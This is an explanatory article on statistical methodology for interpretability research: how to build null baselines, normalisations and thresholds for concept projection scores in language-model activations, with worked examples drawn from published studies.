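# Null baselines and thresholds for concept projection scores in neural network activations

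## What a projection score measures and what a baseline is for

A concept projection score measures how far a neural network's internal state lies along a direction that researchers associate with a concept, such as joy, refusal or the truth of a statement. The score is the dot product of two equally long lists of numbers, one for the network's state and one for the concept (the concept vector). Researchers multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The method takes little compute and works on any model whose internals the researcher can read. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. According to Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, the team covered 171 emotions and built each vector by averaging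 the model's internal state over stories about one emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions.

A projection score has no natural zero or unit. A score of 12 may be exceptional, or it may be what almost any English sentence produces at that point in the model. To find out, researchers need a null baseline, which they get by repeating the measurement with the link to the concept removed.

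### The residual stream, layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, one layer after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position.

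*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector a researcher reads from it at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model studied in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), has 28 layers and 1,024 dimensions, so each token position yields 28 activations of 1,024 numbers.

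The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for a concept in a direction, which may involve all 1,024 coordinates.

Because layers only add, a score also accumulates. If e is the embedding and u₁ to u₂₀ are the updates from the first twenty layers, the dot product of the layer-20 activation h with a vector v is

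h · v = e · v + u₁ · v + u₂ · v + … + u₂₀ · v

Whatever layer 3 adds along the concept direction v stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so a high score at layer 20 may come entirely from layer 3 or from the token embedding.

A text has many token positions, so a researcher who wants one score per text must pick one position or combine several. Nabi read the final token of the prompt, a common choice because in these models only the final position receives information from the whole prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a response, and *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) scores every token and keeps the highest score. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues noted in *SuperActivators* (2025) that the field has no consensus on the best rule. The choice also affects the baseline. The highest score among 500 tokens tends to exceed the highest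 among 50 even when no token relates to the concept, so the baseline needs concept-free texts of similar length, scored by the same rule.

### Building a concept vector as a difference of means

The usual recipe has four steps.

1. Collect one set of texts that contain the concept and one set that do not.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at the chosen layer and position.
3. Average the activations within each set.
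4. Subtract the average for the texts without the concept from the average for the texts with it.

In symbols, with h⁺ for activations from the first set and h⁻ for activations from the second:

d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), and v = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so v points the same way as d and has length 1. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced a version of this method, called "mass-mean probing", as a simple alternative to training a classifier on the activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a dozen detection methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. They found that the difference of means, a trained linear classifier and a more elaborate method of their own performed best, with no significant difference among the three.

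A vector built from layer 20 activations describes that layer. To plot a layer profile, the curve of scores against depth, researchers normally build a new vector at each layer using the same method. *Persona Vectors in Games* does this for altruism at all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5-7B. Neighbouring points on such a curve therefore use different vectors as well as different activations.

The subtraction also picks up every other average difference between the two sets of texts. If the texts with the concept are longer or more formal, or contain more numerals, d will include length, formality or numerals to the extent that the model represents them. The subtraction does not separate these differences from the concept.

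### Four ways to compute the score

Papers use the word "projection" for at least four different quantities. In the table, m is the average activation at the layer over a reference set of texts. The last column shows each quantity calculated for an illustrative activation of length 80, with ‖d‖ = 5, h · v = 12 and m · v = 10.

| Score | Formula | What it keeps | What it discards | Illustrative value |
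|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | h · d | The lengths of both vectors, and any component that all texts share | Nothing along d | 60 |
| Dot product with a unit vector | h · v | The length of the activation and the shared component | The length of d | 12 |
| Centred score | (h − m) · v | The distance from the average text along v | The shared component | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | h · v / ‖h‖ | The angle between activation and concept vector | The length of the activation | 0.15 |

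The part of the activation perpendicular to the concept vector does not affect the raw, unit-vector or centred scores, but it does affect cosine similarity, because it adds to the length ‖h‖ in the denominator.

Goldberg and colleagues define their score as the dot product of the activation and the concept vector. If the vector is an unscaled difference of means, the score depends on ‖d‖, the distance between the two group averages, so a layer where the groups lie far apart will show larger scores for that reason alone. Both Wu and colleagues and *Retrieval is Enough* scale the vector to length 1, which removes this effect. The score still depends on the length of the activation, which usually grows with depth.

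Centring subtracts one fixed number, m · v, from every score at a layer. This preserves the order of the texts and the gaps between them, but moves zero to the average score of the reference set, so a centred score depends on which texts were chosen for that set. A positive score means that a text scores above that average, which is not evidence that the concept is present. Nabi centred the scores of 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions and found group averages of +19.73 and −19.73 at layer 18. The symmetry follows almost directly from the equal group sizes, which put the overall mean halfway between the groups. If nine tenths of the texts had been factual questions, with the same vector and the same gap of 39.46, the factual questions would have averaged roughly −3.9 and the reasoning problems +35.5.

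Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, but it is not an absolute scale. A text that adds a lot of unrelated content to the residual stream lengthens the activation and lowers the cosine, even if the component along v stays the same. The cosine also includes the shared component unless the researcher centres the activations first. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) handles the lack of a natural zero by measuring the cosine with an empathy direction under various personas and reporting each one's difference from the neutral persona "person", averaged over the same 200 help-seekers.

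Another option is to divide scores by a measure of their spread. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, divides projections on a refusal direction by their standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) over ordinary requests. This gives the scores a unit but does not by itself set a zero point.

### Whether one input scores high

Researchers use projection scores to support claims that a particular input scores high, that two groups of inputs differ, or that a concept appears at a particular layer. These claims are easy to confuse because they all use the same dot product, but each needs its own comparison.

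Suppose the text in the table, which scores 12 on the unit-vector measure, was scored at layer 20. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing of interest is going on, here that the text lacks the concept and its score is an ordinary concept-free score. To test it, a researcher scores 1,000 texts without the concept, using the same vector, layer and token rule. Their scores form a null distribution. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, about 310 of the 1,000 texts will score 12 or more.

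That share, 0.31, is the p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. The formula is slightly different for shuffled data. The p-value is not the probability that the concept is absent, which also depends on how common the concept is. With a p-value of 0.31, a score of 12 is ordinary. If the concept-free texts had averaged 2 with the same spread, only about 6 in 1,000 would have reached 12, so the p-value would be 0.006 and the same score would be high.

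A threshold is the score above which the researcher declares the concept present, and the false positive rate is the share of concept-free texts that score above it. For a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is about 16.6 if concept-free texts average 10, and about 8.6 if they average 2. A text that scores 12 passes only the lower threshold.

In real data, scores from texts with and without a concept overlap a good deal. Goldberg and colleagues plotted token scores from a Llama model with 11 billion parameters and marked the 98th percentile of the concept-free scores as a reference line. Many tokens in passages labelled as joyful scored no higher than tokens from texts without joy, though a few scored far above the rest. An unremarkable score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The unit of analysis also matters. By definition, 2% of concept-free tokens score above the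 reference line, so a concept-free text of 300 tokens will contain about six of them on average.

### Whether two groups of inputs differ

A claim about groups requires scores from texts with the concept as well as texts without it. The separation between the two groups, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between their mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. For example, if texts with the concept average 18 with a standard deviation of 4, and concept-free texts average 10, d′ is (18 − 10) / 4 = 2.

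AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the same thing using ranks. It is the probability that a randomly drawn text with the concept scores higher than a randomly drawn text without it. Agarwal (2026) defines it this way for a trained classifier's scores in *PoolBench*, and the definition also applies to projections. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance (*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). For two bell curves with a d′ of 2, AUROC is about 0.92. Calculating AUROC does not require a threshold. At a given layer, the raw, unit-vector and centred scores all give the same d′ and AUROC because they differ only by a fixed multiplier or shift. Cosine similarity can give different values because it divides each text's score by a different length.

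Groups can differ clearly even when many of their members are impossible to classify. Here the AUROC is 0.92, but the text with a score of 12 is still ordinary, and the 5% threshold of 16.6 would miss about a third of the texts that contain the concept.

When a projection score is said to separate two groups by a concept, the baseline is the separation that would arise without that concept. Nabi's experiment, by a single independent author on one small model, shows that the result of this comparison depends heavily on the baseline chosen. The best difference-of-means direction separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.000. A classifier trained on random labels reached only 0.48, about chance, so the procedure does not create separation by itself. But a classifier that saw only the words of each prompt, not the model's activations, reached 0.991. Because the two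 kinds of text differ so much in vocabulary, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model represents reasoning as such, and Nabi claims only that the direction separates the task groups studied.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Their difference-of-means vectors averaged an AUROC of 0.942, which is 0.442 above chance but only 0.028 above the 0.914 average of a simple word-count classifier. The classifier scored this well even though the test texts included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. They attribute its success to statistical regularities in text that a language model had written.

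Choices unrelated to the concept can also produce differences of that size. Across 17 concepts and three models, Agarwal compared 19 rules for combining token positions. With trained classifiers, the best rule averaged 0.780 and the common last-token rule averaged 0.764. On moderately difficult concepts, the gap grew to between 0.04 and 0.11.

### Whether a concept appears at a particular layer

Claims about where a concept is located in a network rest on a layer profile, and often on its highest point. Henry describes the search for a single "best layer", the one with the greatest separation, as the dominant practice in the field. Henry objects that this search shows where a concept is easiest to read, not how it came to be there. In Henry's framework, a zone around layer 10 does not mean that layer 10 "contains" the concept. One zone, for causation in GPT-2-XL, spans all 48 layers.

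In Nabi's profile, the difference of means best separated reasoning from recall at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through the network, with an AUROC of 1.0. This peak is weak evidence that the distinction forms there, because AUROC was already about 0.992 at the start of the profile and later layers could add at most 0.008. The peak's location also depends on the method. On the same model and texts, a direction taken from a trained classifier reached 1.0 at layer 12.

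A claim about layer 18 therefore needs a baseline at every layer to show how much the curve would have risen anyway. It also needs to account for the search across layers, because noise alone will usually make the highest of 28 values look better than a typical one.

How to interpret the text's score of 12 at layer 20 depends on whether concept-free texts average 2 or 10, which can't be determined from the score alone. A null baseline estimates what the score would be if the concept were absent.

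## How activation size and shared direction change scores from layer to layer

Texts without the concept may have an average score of 2 at one layer and 10 at another, even when the concept vector has length 1 at both. Activations usually get longer with depth. Activations from unrelated texts also point partly in the same direction, and a few of their coordinates can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. Any of these properties can make scores rise, fall or peak across layers when the concept is absent.

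### Splitting an activation into a shared mean and a remainder

As before, m is the average activation at a layer over a reference set of texts. Each text's activation h is m plus a remainder r, which differs from text to text and averages to zero:

h = m + r

The dot product with a unit concept vector v splits in the same way:

h · v = m · v + r · v

The first term is the fixed number that centring subtracts. In the earlier example, it accounted for 10 of the text's 12 points, and r accounted for the other 2.

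A difference of means cancels whatever the two groups share, but v can still point partly along m, so m · v need not be zero. If the texts with the concept have activations that are 2% longer on average, the difference d includes roughly 0.02m. When m is long, even a small cosine between m and v can produce a large score. For example, if m has length 70, a cosine of 0.14 produces a score of about 10.

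For cosine similarity, the same sum appears over the length of the activation:

cos(h, v) = (m · v + r · v) / ‖m + r‖

Suppose r, the part of h that depends on the text, has length 39 and is perpendicular to the shared mean m, so that h has length 80. The cosine is 12/80 = 0.15, of which m contributes 0.125 and r contributes 0.025. If m is twice as long at the next layer, while r and all the angles stay the same, the dot product rises from 12 to 22. The cosine barely changes (0.151), but r's contribution to it falls from 0.025 to 0.014. A longer shared mean thus raises the dot product and shrinks the differences in cosine between texts. If m and r both grow by the same factor, the dot product grows by that factor and the cosine does not change.

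### Activations get longer with depth

Each layer adds an update vector to the residual stream, so the running total tends to get longer. The sum of 28 updates of equal length would be about 5.3 times as long as one update (the square root of 28) if their directions were unrelated, and 28 times as long if they all pointed the same way. A layer can also cancel part of what earlier layers added, which shortens the total.

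*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a layer profile in which this growth accounts for most of the rise. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 28 layers, to prefer owls. Each copy, called a teacher, then wrote number sequences, and a filter discarded any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, had it write sequences for the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations.

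At each layer, Vo and colleagues averaged the difference between the teachers' activations and the original model's activations on the same prompts, and scaled the result to length 1. A model's score was the distance it had moved from the original model along this vector:

score = v · (h of the trained model − h of the original model)

Both activations come from the same prompt, so the subtraction removes the mean vector that the two models share. Even so, the mean score rose from +0.23 at layer 1 to a peak of +156.2 at layer 27, then dropped to +108.4 at the last layer. On its own, the curve suggests that the owl preference is almost 700 times as strong at layer 27 as at layer 1.

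The score divided by the average activation length at each layer was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. Vo and colleagues described the rise in the unscaled scores as "mostly residual-norm growth rather than signal" (the norm of a vector is its length). Length also explains the drop in the unscaled scores from layer 27 to layer 28. The average length fell from 410.8 to 285.2, while the scaled score was about 0.38 at both layers. Scaling also removes the peak at layer 27, since 0.38 is below the value at layer 24. But the scaled score more than doubled between layers 8 and 16, so length does not explain the early part of the curve.

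The same study shows that a positive score at a layer is weak evidence that the direction can produce the behavior there. In the three lineages of models that passed on the trait, the score was positive on all 20 test prompts at every layer. Vo and colleagues also added the teacher vector to the original model's residual stream, one layer at a time. At the strongest dose they reported, 98.3% of responses mentioned owls when the vector was added at layer 26, but no more than 2% did when it was added at any layer from 1 to 20.

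### An unnormalised concept vector compounds the growth

Vo and colleagues used a unit vector at every layer. A raw difference of means also grows with depth, because it is computed from activations that get longer. Zhong and Li (2026) reported this growth in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* for a "compliant persona" vector, which they built from prompts telling a model to answer everything and prompts telling it to withhold information.

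| Model | Length at layer 0 | Length at layer 20 | Length near or at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 4.9 | 61 (layer 32) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.2 | 37 | 135 (layer 27) |

The dot product with the raw vector d contains both lengths:

h · d = ‖h‖ × ‖d‖ × cos(h, d)

If every activation becomes k times as long and no angle changes, d also becomes k times as long, so the score with the raw vector becomes k² times as large. Suppose an activation has a constant cosine of 0.1 with the Qwen vector, while its length grows from 100 at layer 20 to 400 at layer 27. The score rises from 10 to 40 with a unit vector, but from 370 to 5,400 with the raw vector, almost fifteenfold, although the activation is no better aligned with the persona.

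The growth does not affect Zhong and Li's results in this way, because they compared directions by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and rescaled the vectors to a common length before adding them to the model. It would affect a plot of dot products against depth made with the stored vectors, which keep their raw lengths.

### Activations from unrelated texts point in similar directions

A set of vectors is isotropic if it has no preferred direction and anisotropic if it does. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different sentences. This average would be zero in an isotropic space. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then climbed steeply, so that in layer 12, the last, the vectors for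 two random words pointed in almost the same direction. Anisotropy did not rise at every layer in every model, since it fell between BERT's last two layers.

The split into m and r gives these numbers a simple interpretation. If the remainders of two words are unrelated to each other and to m, and have similar lengths, then

average cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)

An average cosine of 0.6 between pairs of activations means the shared mean, m, accounts for about 60% of an activation's squared length. At an average of 0.99, m is about ten times as long as the remainder, r, so the cosine between any activation and any concept vector is nearly the cosine between m and that vector.

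Ethayarajh corrected for this with a separate baseline at each layer. To measure how much a word's representation depends on context, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine between its occurrences in different sentences, then subtracted the average cosine between random words at that layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would suggest that context hardly matters if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words typically are. After this correction, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar than random words, even when their raw cosines were high.

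### A few coordinates can dominate the score

Anisotropy can come from a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 coordinates per activation. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". Researchers have since found similar outliers, called massive activations, in larger language models.

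In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180.0, while the other 767 had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. A typical entry in a 768-entry unit vector has a size of about 0.036. If the concept vector has an entry of that size at the large coordinate, that coordinate adds about 6.5 to the projection score. All the others together typically contribute less than 1, if they vary independently and the concept vector has no special relation to them. The large coordinate also shrinks cosine similarity with concept vectors that have no weight on it. A value of 180 lengthens an otherwise typical activation from about 21 to 181, which reduces the cosine with such a vector to about an eighth of its former size.

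A large coordinate distorts scores differently depending on whether its value changes from token to token. If it is nearly constant, it belongs to m and shifts every score by the same amount. If it varies a lot, it belongs to r and changes which texts score highest. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by deleting the dominant coordinates and recalculating the cosines, and found that pairs of tokens that had looked similar often no longer did. When they deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. When they deleted three from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 23.2%.

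These coordinates also affected the models' output less than their size suggests. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero, the rogue dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the models' predictions most. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Texts with particular punctuation may therefore score high on a concept vector that has some weight on these dimensions, and this effect can differ in size between neighbouring layers.

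### Dividing by length

Dividing scores by activation length addresses the growth with depth. Dividing a score by the activation's own length gives cosine similarity. Dividing by the average length at the layer, as Vo and colleagues did, puts the layers on a more similar scale without changing the order of the texts within a layer. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also used the layer's average activation length, but to set the size of a vector they added to the residual stream. Making the vector's size a fraction of that average let them compare snapshots of a model from different stages of training, whose activation lengths varied widely.

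A researcher can also remove differences in activation length before building the concept vector. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scaled each activation to length 1 before averaging the two groups, which stops a few very long activations from dominating a group's average.

None of these versions removes the shared mean, and a massive activation can dominate the vector's length. Chance scores also still differ from layer to layer. Vo and colleagues built sham directions by splitting a set of neutral prompts in half and taking the difference between the halves, so the directions carried no trait content. At layer 16, these had an average absolute cosine of 0.108 and a maximum of 0.368. At layer 24, the average was 0.050 and the maximum 0.176. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore within the sham range at layer 16 but above it at layer 24.

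### Centring and whitening

Centring leaves only r · v, so it also removes the offset from large constant coordinates. The mean must be computed at the same layer and with the same token rule as the score. If the reference texts often contain the concept, m includes some of it, and centring subtracts that part too. Centring does not remove the growth of r. In the owl profile, for example, the scores were already differences from the original model, and they still rose to 156.2.

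A researcher who wants a centred cosine should subtract the mean, then divide by ‖r‖. In the earlier example, where m doubled in length between two layers, this gives 2/39, or 0.051, at both layers. Dividing by ‖h‖ and then subtracting the average cosine would give about 0.025 and 0.014, a fall caused entirely by the longer mean.

Coordinates that vary a lot need a further step. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and the apparent decline in representation quality that earlier work had reported in later layers disappeared.

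Whitening does the same for every direction in the space, not only the coordinate axes. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying centred activations by Σ^(−1/2) gives them a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and removes the correlations between coordinates. If the concept vector goes through the same transformation, the score becomes

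whitened score = (h − m) · Σ⁻¹d

The whitened score is a projection along a new direction, Σ⁻¹d. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, and that d is (5, 1). The unwhitened score depends mostly on the first coordinate. Whitening replaces d with (0.05, 1), so the second coordinate supplies about 80% of the score's variance. This is an improvement if the first coordinate tracks punctuation and the second tracks the concept, but it amplifies noise if the difference of 1 in the second coordinate arose by chance in a small sample.

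Whitening also needs a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,096 texts, Σ has no inverse, so researchers must first stabilise it, for example by adding a constant to the diagonal. The choice of constant affects the scores. Another problem is that whitening shrinks the direction that represents a concept if the concept accounts for much of the variation in the reference texts.

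### Comparing each layer with neutral text

For a layer profile, the most direct correction is often to score a set of neutral texts at every layer and express the test score in units of their spread:

z = (s − mean) / SD

Here s is the test text's projection score at one layer. The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from neutral texts scored with the same vector, layer and token rule. If m is the average activation over these neutral texts, subtracting the mean score removes m · v and leaves r · v, where r is the test text's activation minus m. Dividing by the SD then expresses r · v relative to its typical size. Lengthening every activation, or the concept vector, by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator equally, so z stays the same. Unlike whitening, the z-score keeps the original concept direction and needs only two estimates per layer.

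The following table shows an illustrative text at three layers. The min-max column rescales the raw scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Neutral mean | Neutral SD | Text's score | Min-max score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 28 | 1 | 0.8 |

The raw score rises more than elevenfold between layers 5 and 25, while the z-score falls from 3.0 to 0.8. If the neutral scores are normally distributed, only about one neutral text in 740 would score this high at layer 5, compared with about one in five at layer 25. The raw score is highest at the end of the network, in the layer where the text's score is least unusual compared with those of neutral texts.

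A z-score can mislead when scores on the neutral texts barely vary. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting tokens, so a researcher who reads the final token gets identical embeddings for every prompt, and the SD before the first layer is zero. In the earliest layers the SD may be tiny, so a trivial difference produces a very large z-score. Plotting the SD next to the z-score makes this easy to spot. Using more texts also makes the estimated SD more accurate. For bell-shaped scores, its typical error is about 10% with 50 texts and 5% with 200.

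The conversion from z-scores to rarity fails when the distribution is not bell-shaped. Scores taken from the highest-scoring token in a text often have a long upper tail, so a z of 3 or more is much more common than one in 740. Counting how many neutral texts score higher is safer in that case, and the same counts can be used to set a threshold. The choice of neutral text also matters, because a baseline of encyclopedia articles may make any chat prompt look unusual, whatever concept the vector represents.

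### Min-max scaling hides the baseline

Some layer profiles run from 0 to 1 because the researchers rescaled them with the smallest and largest scores in the plot:

scaled score = (s − min) / (max − min)

Min-max scaling makes curves with different ranges easy to plot together, but it replaces the neutral mean and SD with the profile's own minimum and maximum. Within a single profile, the highest layer always gets 1 and the lowest always gets 0, unless the profile is flat. A concept-free text whose cosines range from −0.03 to 0.03 therefore peaks at 1, just like a text whose cosines reach 0.45. In the table, layer 25 has a scaled score of 1 although the text is ordinary there, and layer 5 has a scaled score of 0 although the text is exceptional there.

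Zou and colleagues used this scaling when studying whether models can report changes to their own activations. They added a concept vector to the activation at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". At each layer, they built a direction from the difference between trials in which the model named a position and trials in which it answered "none", and scored held-out trials by cosine similarity. They then scaled the scores within each model, using one minimum and one maximum for all layers and both groups of trials.

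Both groups are scaled with the same minimum and maximum, so the scaling preserves their order and the relative size of the gaps between them, and does not undermine the finding that the groups separate in intermediate layers. But the scaled plot does not show whether the cosines at those layers were near 0.05 or near 0.5, so a reader cannot compare them with the cosines of a sham direction. A reader also cannot compare the size of the gap across the three models, because each model has its own minimum and maximum. Scaling a baseline curve with the same two numbers as the groups and drawing it on the same plot would allow the comparison with a sham direction. If the baseline were scaled separately, that comparison would be lost because the baseline's highest layer would also reach 1.

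## Comparing a concept vector with random directions

A random-direction baseline keeps the same texts, layer and token rule but replaces the concept vector with random directions. It estimates how large a score or separation would be along a direction that nobody chose for its meaning. If the activations are already stored, the baseline takes very little compute because the model does not have to be run again.

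### Drawing and scoring the directions

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw d numbers independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where d is the number of coordinates in an activation.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a random unit vector, w.
3. Score the same activations with w instead of the concept vector v, and compute the statistic that the claim rests on, such as an average score, d′ or AUROC.
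4. Repeat with many new draws, and count how many give a value at least as extreme as the concept vector's.

Drawing each coordinate from the same bell curve makes every direction equally likely (isotropic), whereas drawing each one evenly between −1 and 1 would favour directions towards the corners of a cube. Scoring 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates with 1,000 directions takes about four billion multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second.

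### The spread of a random cosine

Let u be any fixed unit vector. Because w is equally likely to point anywhere, rotating the axes does not change its distribution, so u can serve as the first axis. The cosine between w and u is then simply w₁, the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of w₁² is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and

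SD of cos(w, u) = 1/√d

With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of the cosine between a concept vector and a random direction is 1/64, or about 0.016, so roughly 95% of these cosines fall between −0.031 and 0.031. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) drew 320 random directions for Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates, and measured their cosines with a concept vector. The standard deviation was 0.0141, compared with a predicted 0.0140.

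The projection score is the cosine multiplied by the activation's length, ‖h‖, so scores on random directions have a standard deviation of ‖h‖/√d. The earlier illustrative text has an activation of length 80, so in a model with d = 4,096 coordinates, its scores on random directions would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. Its score of 12 on the concept vector is more than nine standard deviations above that mean, yet about 310 of 1,000 concept-free texts scored at least as high on the same vector.

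These results do not conflict, because one compares v with other directions and the other compares the text with other texts. Centring removes the 10 points that come from the shared mean, but not the whole discrepancy. The remainder r has length 39, so its projections onto random directions have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.61, and the text's remaining 2 points are more than three standard deviations from that mean. Compared with other texts, 2 points is only half a standard deviation, because concept-free texts have a standard deviation of about 4 along v but only about 0.6 along a typical random direction. Exceeding the random-direction baseline therefore shows that v is an unusual direction without showing that the text is unusual.

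### Directions that follow the activations' own spread

The 1/√d result holds for a random w whatever the activations look like. It fails for two vectors that both come from activations, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. For two independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√k, where k = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

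The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr Σ is the total variance over all coordinates. The number k acts as an effective number of dimensions, and it equals d only when the variance is the same in every direction. If 16 of 4,096 directions carry half the variance and the other 4,080 share the rest evenly, k is about 64 and the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.125, eight times the isotropic value.

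Measured cosines can be much larger than isotropic directions would give. At layer 16 of a model with 3,584 coordinates, the sham directions that Vo and colleagues built from neutral prompts had an average absolute cosine of 0.108, while isotropic directions would average about 0.013.

A cut-off based on 1/√d is therefore lenient when both vectors come from activations. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares concept vectors built from text with vectors built from images, in three models that generate both. The paper counts a cosine as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, which is between 0.028 and 0.036 for these models. A cosine of 0.05 would pass, but two vectors with no concept in common could easily reach it if the activations vary mostly along a few dozen directions.

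A stricter baseline uses random directions drawn with the activations' covariance. The researcher estimates Σ from ordinary text, multiplies each Gaussian draw by Σ^(1/2), and scales the result to length 1. The resulting directions lie mostly along those in which activations vary most. In the 16-direction example, the variance of scores along such a direction is typically 64 times the variance along an isotropic one.

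Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. Earlier work found that replacing an activation with this approximation changed the model's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on about two million tokens in GPT-2 small, using random directions that matched the covariance of real activations. These directions changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoder's approximation did, although the agreement varied considerably by layer.

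They built each matched direction by subtracting one random draw from another, which cancels the shared mean. Subtracting one real activation from another, both from texts other than the one being tested, had almost the same effect and did not require estimating Σ. They also corrected a flaw in an earlier baseline, in which each direction ran from the original activation h towards a random one. Such a direction contains −h, which would add −‖h‖² to the same text's projection score before scaling. A text's random directions should therefore never be built from its own activation.

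### How well a random direction separates two groups

A random direction can also separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ the covariance within a group. Along a random unit vector w, the gap between the group averages is w · δ, which has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖δ‖/√d. The variance within a group is wᵀΣw, which averages tr Σ/d and stays close to that value unless a few directions carry most of the variance. Dividing the gap by the within-group standard deviation cancels d:

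d′ ≈ a normal variable with mean 0 and SD ‖δ‖ / √(tr Σ)

A random direction separates the groups about as well in a wide model as in a narrow one if the ratio ‖δ‖²/tr Σ is the same. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to both δ and most of the noise, so projecting onto them shrinks the noise along with the gap between the groups.

If both groups have bell-shaped scores and the threshold sits halfway between their averages, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. About half of all random directions point the wrong way and score below 50%. Reversing those directions makes the average accuracy

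½ + (1/π) × arctan(‖δ‖ / (2√(tr Σ)))

When ‖δ‖²/tr Σ is 0.4, d′ has a standard deviation of 0.63. The arctangent of half that is 0.306. Dividing by π gives 0.097, and adding this to 0.5 gives an average accuracy of about 60%. The table gives the same calculation for other ratios.

| ‖δ‖²/tr Σ | Average AUROC, signs left random | Middle 95% of AUROC values | Average accuracy, sign chosen to fit | Accuracy that 5% of directions exceed, sign chosen to fit |
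|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 53% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 65% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.003 to 0.997 | 75% | 97.5% |

A researcher can compute the ratio from the stored activations before drawing any random directions. In small samples the ratio comes out too high, because chance moves the group averages apart. With n texts in each group, chance adds about 2/n to it, or 0.02 for 100 texts per group.

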